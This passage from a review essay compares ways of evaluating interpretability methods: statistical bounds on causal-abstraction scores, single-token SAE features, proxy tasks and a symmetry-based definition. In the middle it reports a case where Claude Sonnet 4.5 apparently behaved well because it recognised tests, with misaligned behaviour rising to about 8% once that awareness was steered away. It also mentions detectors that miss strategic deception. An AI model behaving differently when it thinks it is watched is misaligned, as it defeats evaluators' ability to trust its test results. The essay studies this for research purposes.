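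The usual bound also assumes that researchers fix the number of swaps in advance. They often check the results as they go and stop when the score looks convincing, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often researchers check. After 1,000 swaps, the simplest version has a margin of 9.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the usual bound. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments.

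Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this without changing the claim being tested, as long as some swaps still come from the original population and researchers weight each result to correct for how often they chose that type of swap.

A score's meaning depends on the population of interventions. If each variable in a simple model has a 10% chance of being swapped, the score describes fairly mild interventions, and at 50% it describes much more severe ones. In tests on networks that classify handwritten digits and on circuits in GPT-2 small, Asiaee found that scores were sensitive to such choices and that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. The statistical guarantees apply only to the number being measured, so if that number overstates an effect, more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct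 the overstatement.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested simple SAE features that each respond to a single word and its variants. The correct interpretation of these features is clear, so researchers can compare them directly across SAEs. The study covered 3.9 million features in six models. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, setting such features to zero significantly lowered the model's score for the word.

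Many of these effects are small for features called "necessary". Removing a feature for an ordinary noun lowered the word's log odds by 0.063 on average, reducing its odds relative to another word by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the log odds fell by 0.522 on average, reducing the odds by about 41%.

The results also depended on the SAE family. Features from two families, GemmaScope and BatchTopK, were hard to replace. With LlamaScope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank in 96% to 98% of cases. Changing only the activation function reversed the difference between families, so Cho and colleagues suspect that other aspects of training explain it. If even a feature for one word can be important in one SAE and redundant in another, a claim about a more abstract feature should specify the SAE.

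### Success on practical tasks

Some researchers think all these scores are the wrong standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained why it had largely given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now judges methods by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a more distant goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would persuade researchers that they were closer to that goal. The team would judge attempts at complete reverse-engineering in the same way.

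Their best argument comes from their own work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity, but couldn't say how useful a better score was. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a probe using a few SAE features would work better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be largely false. SAEs were also disappointing at removing knowledge from models, although they remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

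The team also describes a success at Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. The result was useful even though the researchers understood very little about how the model recognised a test.

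Work aimed at understanding can meet this standard, because Nanda and colleagues count a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour, including a prediction about an intervention, as a proxy task. They also accept that researchers can overfit to a proxy. For example, a lie detector that only picks up cases where a model writes that it is about to lie could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend regularly looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal.

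Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy carries over to the real goal only if the evidence rules out rival explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They regard the SAE probes that failed on new data as an example, because the training data didn't determine which features would generalise.

The Sonnet experiment shows why this reply is important. Subtracting the vector may have removed the model's awareness of being tested and revealed how it behaves otherwise, or it may have disturbed the model in a way that made it behave worse. If a rise in misaligned behaviour to 8% is equally likely under both explanations, it is no evidence for one over the other. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out side effects a core difficulty of this kind of task. One check would be to subtract other vectors of the same size and see whether misaligned behaviour rises as much.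 If the chance that it won't is 90% under the first explanation and 30% under the second, finding that it doesn't would triple the odds of the first explanation relative to the second.

Both positions call for tests under changed conditions, and they differ mainly on whether identifiability theory helps researchers choose those tests. Joshi and colleagues say the theory makes failures like that of the SAE probes predictable, but their example is a failure that had already happened. The pragmatic approach has the better record so far, but it is weakest when the goal concerns future models, because nobody can check the proxy against them. In that case, researchers may have only an argument about which rival explanations remain.

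The four-concept experiment supports both sides. The correlation scores failed as a guide to steering, as Nanda and colleagues would expect of scores that aren't tied to a task. But a task that measured only whether steering made sentences more positive would have counted the features as a success. Only measurements of the other concepts showed the side effects.

### A definition based on symmetries

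Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, object that researchers can't test whether a model is interpretable, or design one that is, without a formal definition. By a symmetry they mean a transformation that preserves some structure. Their definition has four:

1. **Inference equivariance.** A person can predict the model's output. Translating the input into human terms and reasoning from there gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
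2. **Information invariance.** The model works with a much smaller set of variables that keeps everything relevant to the task.
3. **Concept-closure invariance.** Translation between the model's variables and human words preserves which objects a word applies to. "Black" can become "noir", but not "un".
4. **Structural invariance.** The model combines its variables in a way that the person can reason about.

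The first requirement resembles causal abstraction, with a human's mental model in place of the simple causal model. Checking it directly is infeasible for most inputs, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible values. The second requirement makes the check manageable by reducing the number of variables.

The fourth makes interpretability depend on the user. A student who can only add up weighted inputs can't interpret a model that computes XOR, because no weighted sum reproduces it. A researcher who can also use the term $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ can, since XOR is $x_1 + x_2 - 2\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. SAEs fail this standard if an arbitrary network connects their features to the output, even if each feature is clear.

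The proposal is attractive because it specifies what a score should measure. A correlation score covers part of the third requirement and none of the fourth. Barbiero and colleagues also argue that the approach can include new requirements as researchers discover them. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026) develops a similar approach into a way of designing models. It starts from three premises about users with limited reasoning ability: the model's concepts must match theirs, they must be able to interact with it formally, and its reasoning must stay within their limits.

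Joshi and colleagues object that Barbiero and colleagues don't explain how breaking a symmetry leads to a particular failure of an existing method. They also argue that a definition that favours human concepts may lead researchers to overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour but has no human name.

The second objection is more serious for networks that already exist. Barbiero and colleagues mainly describe how to build a model that a given person can follow, so it makes sense for them to require that person's own concepts. But training a language model to predict text doesn't restrict it to those concepts. One of its variables could be interventionally meaningful and still fail the third requirement because nobody has a word for it.
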